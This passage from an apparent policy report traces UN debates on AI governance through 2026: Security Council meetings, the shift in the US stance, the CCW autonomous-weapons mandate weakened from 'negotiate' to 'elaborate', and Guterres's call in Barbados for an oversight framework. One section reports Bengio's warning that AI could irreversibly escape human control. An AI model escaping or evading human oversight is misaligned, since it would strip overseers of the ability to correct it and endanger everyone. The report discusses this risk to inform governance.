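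Guterres had earlier asked for the Panel and the Dialogue to be created. Now that both existed, he asked governments to nominate diverse experts to the Panel, give it resources, protect its independence, and participate fully in the Dialogue. He called the two bodies practical tools for making AI safer and more accountable. He did not remind the Council that neither body could discuss military AI.

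He did not ask for an agency either, though the end of his speech echoed the idea. He recalled that the world had dealt with dangerous technologies before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing on rules and building institutions. Two of his three models in 2023 came from those fields. Cambodia, which was not a Council member, did ask outright for a dedicated AI body under the Secretary-General, citing his 2023 policy brief.

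### Bengio's warning about losing control

Guterres did not mention people losing control of advanced AI systems, but the next speaker, Yoshua Bengio, made it one of his main subjects. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

Bengio said the trend in AI capabilities had surprised even specialists like him. If it continued, AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and companies' use of AI in their own research might speed this up. He said scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" and that will always follow instructions. If AI surpassed human abilities before anyone solved that problem, he believed, it could irreversibly escape human control and put all of humanity at risk. He said governments should plan for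 this even if the probability was small.

The forecast is the less certain part of the argument, and Bengio said that he had no crystal ball. But his conclusion only requires the forecast to be plausible. Yann LeCun also expected AI to surpass human intelligence one day, but had trusted guardrails to keep it obedient. Bengio argued that nobody yet knew how to build reliable guardrails.

Bengio also warned that AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few companies or countries, and help malicious users carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons. He asked for much more safety research, international "red lines" against unacceptable risks, and technology to verify that countries keep their agreements. Verification was the weak point of the agency Guterres had imagined in 2023. Bengio said researchers were working on software and hardware verification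 methods.

Other speakers discussed dangers on this scale. Russia's representative said that a race to develop AI without enough attention to safety could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, agreed with "the Secretary-General" that AI was an existential threat, as her country's representative had done in December 2024, although Guterres had not said so at either meeting.

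The remarks of Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, were closer to Guterres's fourth priority. She argued that developers had focused mostly on larger datasets and more computing power, so only a handful of companies in a few countries could build the best models. She wanted research into smaller systems that learn from far less data, and models that work well in languages other than English. She said that because companies look for short-term profit, governments and international bodies would have to fund the riskier experiments, along with shared datasets and computing power.

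### The United States changes its position

In December 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked the Council to help set AI norms and eventually enforce them. Donald Trump became president a month later. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

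Kratsios argued that broad overregulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" he thought were holding the technology back. He offered exports of American AI to allies and trading partners in place of global governance. He accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states, but the safeguards he promised for national security uses would come from American law.

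The change was greater in principle than in practice. Blinken had promoted voluntary guidelines and had not backed a weapons treaty or a UN agency. The Panel and the Dialogue do not exercise "centralized control" either, since the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue produces a summary. The United States had let the Assembly create both without a vote only a month earlier.

Guterres had lost American backing on AI. The Biden administration had introduced the General Assembly's first AI resolution and put AI on the Council's agenda. Kratsios did not mention the American declaration on responsible military AI, which Blinken had promoted in the same chamber. Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis mentioned it and credited it to the United States.

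### What governments wanted from the Council

China, by contrast, moved towards stronger support for a Council role. In December 2024 it had not said that the Council should stay out of AI. At the September 2025 debate, its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance and in managing new security risks "indispensable". He wanted the Council to explore uses of AI in peacekeeping and to promote a joint response to its misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. These tasks would do little to constrain the major military powers. He asked major countries to be prudent and responsible in their military use of AI.

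Russia repeated that the Council was too small and too Western to deal with AI, and that military questions belonged in Geneva and other specialised forums. But it asked members not to read this as hostility to the UN as a whole, and it welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue. These give every country a voice, as Russia had demanded, and neither can address military AI.

Pirc Musar of Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on developments in AI that affect peace and security. All three meetings so far had depended on a Council president choosing the subject, and regular briefings would end that dependence. She also wanted the Council to consider AI when it discusses the protection of civilians, humanitarian aid and UN personnel.

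Morocco, which was not a Council member, proposed an approach like resolution 1540, which in 2004 obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI would bind every UN member without a new treaty. But Russia could veto it, and states would struggle to keep a downloadable AI model from terrorists.

The Council did not vote on anything that afternoon. According to Security Council Report, South Korea aimed to encourage discussion and the sharing of good practice. The Council appears to have adopted no resolution or presidential statement on AI at this meeting or the two before it. Security Council Report's description of the Council's work on AI up to September 2025 mentions only the formal meetings and several "Arria-formula" meetings, informal gatherings that take no decisions. The closest the Council had come to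 a text on AI was still the presidential statement of October 2024, which concerned scientific advances in general.

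## The missed weapons deadline and the November 2026 debate

Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It was also his last year in office, as his second term ends on 31 December. His last chance to come close to meeting that deadline was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The parties hold these conferences about every five years, and this one had to decide what would follow the expert group's work on autonomous weapons.

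### What the experts had agreed by September

Since 2024 the experts, chaired by the Netherlands, had been drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant writing the parts of an agreement before deciding whether it would bind the states that joined. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries thought so, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

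The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They asked states to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and to suitably limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation. They also said people should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes these points from the conference papers in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It adds that the experts wanted precautions against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily.

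The ICRC thought this far too little. It complained that the experts had failed to agree on any prohibition or restriction and had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC said the second ban had wide support, but the experts left it out of their final text.

The experts did not count a weapon as autonomous if the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. This affects Guterres's larger worry, because he had told the Council in December 2024 that algorithms were reportedly helping to select targets in current wars. If an officer approves each target and the moment of attack, the software falls outside the definition, even if the officer has only seconds to check its suggestions. A treaty based on this text could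 therefore meet his request on autonomous weapons without restricting the use of such software.

### Who wanted a treaty, and who objected

Most governments favoured negotiating. On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, so at least three of the Security Council's five permanent members withheld their support. Halfway through the Geneva conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

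Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable: the experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. They argued that the open questions should be addressed in the negotiations and did not need another round of discussion.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States explained that it preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

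The point about revision is fair, since the technology changes faster than a treaty can be amended. The point about speed is weaker. Under the American proposal, the experts would have had until the end of 2029 to produce a first version and would have reported to the next review conference in 2031. That is four years later than the seven countries' draft treaty. Even if autonomy can protect civilians, that does not count against the bans the ICRC wanted, because nobody can properly use a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

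Russia had told Guterres in 2025 that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the Russian delegation in Geneva said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account is openly partisan.

Japan had made a better case for caution in a statement to the UN in 2024. It wanted effective rules more than binding ones, and thought rules would be effective only if the countries with advanced technology took part. If the United States, Russia, China and North Korea all stayed out of a protocol, Japan would be giving up options that its neighbours kept. This is a serious objection to a treaty that only some states are willing to join, although it also gives the other states a reason to hold out.

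### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, which means they adopt a text if no party objects when the chair presents it. One party can therefore block a text that the other 127 support. A majority that wants something has to keep offering weaker versions until the last objector gives way, and the objector loses nothing by waiting.

According to Løvold, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They met anyway and worked from a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority had backed early in the week.

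Løvold describes how the text was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the text on the screen still called for the parties to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

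Guterres had used the same phrase in December 2024. Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate". The conference's final document does not name the objectors, but its president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

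### A mandate until 2028

The parties told the experts to write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The experts must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. They must then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, and report in 2028.

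| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

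The parties agreed to keep the date the treaty's supporters wanted and to hold shorter meetings, as the United States wanted. The first session starts on 1 March 2027. The parties also agreed to hire one more full-time official to support the work.

Reactions to the result differed widely. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity, though it saw the large majority in support of negotiations as a strong signal.

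Optimists can point out that the experts, who until 2026 could only collect elements of an agreement, are now supposed to write the agreement itself. Thöni expected them to work out which weapons the law already forbids and which states can regulate, which is close to the two-tier plan Guterres published in 2023. But he was describing what the process should do, and the parties had already deleted the words that would have required it. Whether the instrument is binding depends on a recommendation that the experts must also reach by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a treaty again in 2028.

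Some campaigners have therefore given up on the Geneva talks. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on risks from advanced technology, said that "we must take the issue elsewhere" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). The obvious alternatives are the General Assembly, which decides by majority, and a separate conference of willing states. Governments used such a conference to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the CCW had only restricted them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty, the outcome Japan feared for autonomous weapons. Supporters of a separate treaty can reply that a ban with many members but no great powers would still be more than the Geneva talks have produced.

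### A new deadline, set in Barbados

Two days after the conference ended, Guterres attended a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

Guterres had already called for the framework in his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, and in Barbados he set a date for it. In the September speech he also asked the countries that lead in AI to share information on new safety risks and cooperate on testing. He asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", according to Slodkowski's Reuters report *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

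He also said that governments would need a common understanding of new risks for it, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that one country can learn from another's accident. Airlines and their regulators have long worked this way. This is harder with AI because a company or an army may be the only witness to its own near miss and may prefer to keep quiet about it.

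Guterres argued that international oversight was necessary to keep AI under human control (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). At the Council's previous two meetings on AI, he had left others, such as Yoshua Bengio, to raise that concern.

The hosts also had other priorities. Mia Mottley, the prime minister, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's closing appeal, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

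Guterres will be out of office for nearly all of the year he allowed for the framework. His successor will have to pursue it, most likely at the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2027, which will last two days at most.

### The speech of 24 November

The next day Guterres spoke at a Security Council open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The subject was broader than AI, but his speech, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), was mostly about AI.

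He told the Council that governments should use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to build "effective cooperation". By this he meant common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and common methods to evaluate and verify risks and the safeguards they require. He repeated his call for a framework with independent oversight.

He then called for AI companies to answer for what they build. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said, and argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account. In 2023 he had mentioned the companies' lead only as an obstacle to governing AI. His comparison implies quite strict regulation, because a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner or a medicine until a regulator has approved it. He did not say whether AI models should need such approval, or from whom.

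His warnings about war were similar to those in his earlier speeches, with a few additions. He said AI-enabled targeting was within reach of armed groups as well as states, a fear he had raised in 2023 but dropped the following year. He also warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", meaning that a commander might blame the machine for an unlawful killing.

On nuclear weapons he combined his two previous positions. He called the potential integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communication systems a recipe for catastrophe, which recalls his stricter demand of December 2024. These systems also carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces, so his objection covered much more than the final decision to use the weapons. But he required only the narrower rule of September 2025, that humans alone make that decision.

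Guterres was more definite about resources than he had been in December 2024. He said that the rush for minerals and the energy and water used by data centres were already inflaming tensions within communities and between countries.

On autonomous weapons, he told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as UN News reported in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He asked governments to urgently launch negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2023 he had asked them to conclude one by 2026, so he was now admitting that they had not begun. (The Associated Press wrote after Geneva that his deadline had been for launching talks, which understates the failure.) Less than four weeks before, the United States and Russia had voted in the General Assembly committee against launching negotiations, and China had abstained. The United States and Russia had also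 just kept negotiations out of the Geneva mandate.

### Close to the agency of 2023, without the agency

Much of what Guterres wanted in November 2026 resembles the work he had in mind for a UN agency in July 2023. He wanted common baselines, like those the International Civil Aviation Organization writes for aircraft, and verification, like that done by the International Atomic Energy Agency. He had not asked for either in September 2025.

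Guterres had also moved closer to the position of Jack Clark of Anthropic, who stressed in 2023 that regulators need ways to measure AI systems. Shared evaluation methods would be useful even if governments never created an agency.

Guterres did not name an institution to do the overseeing, and he did not propose giving it the right to enter a data centre or demand a company's test results. Without such a right, independent oversight depends on what companies and governments choose to disclose. His advisers had declined to recommend an agency in 2024. Under a "framework", governments can agree on the tasks first and argue about the powers later, or never agree on the powers at all.

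Guterres also told the Council that the line between civilian and military uses of AI was blurring. If he is right, the work of the Panel and the Dialogue will become harder, because their mandates exclude military AI.

That leaves a gap that the Security Council could partly fill. Guterres said the Council had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. Six days before the debate, the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time. It resembles the working group Yi Zeng suggested in 2023. An informal group cannot make decisions for the Council, but if it keeps meeting, members can discuss military AI without waiting for a Council president to choose the subject.
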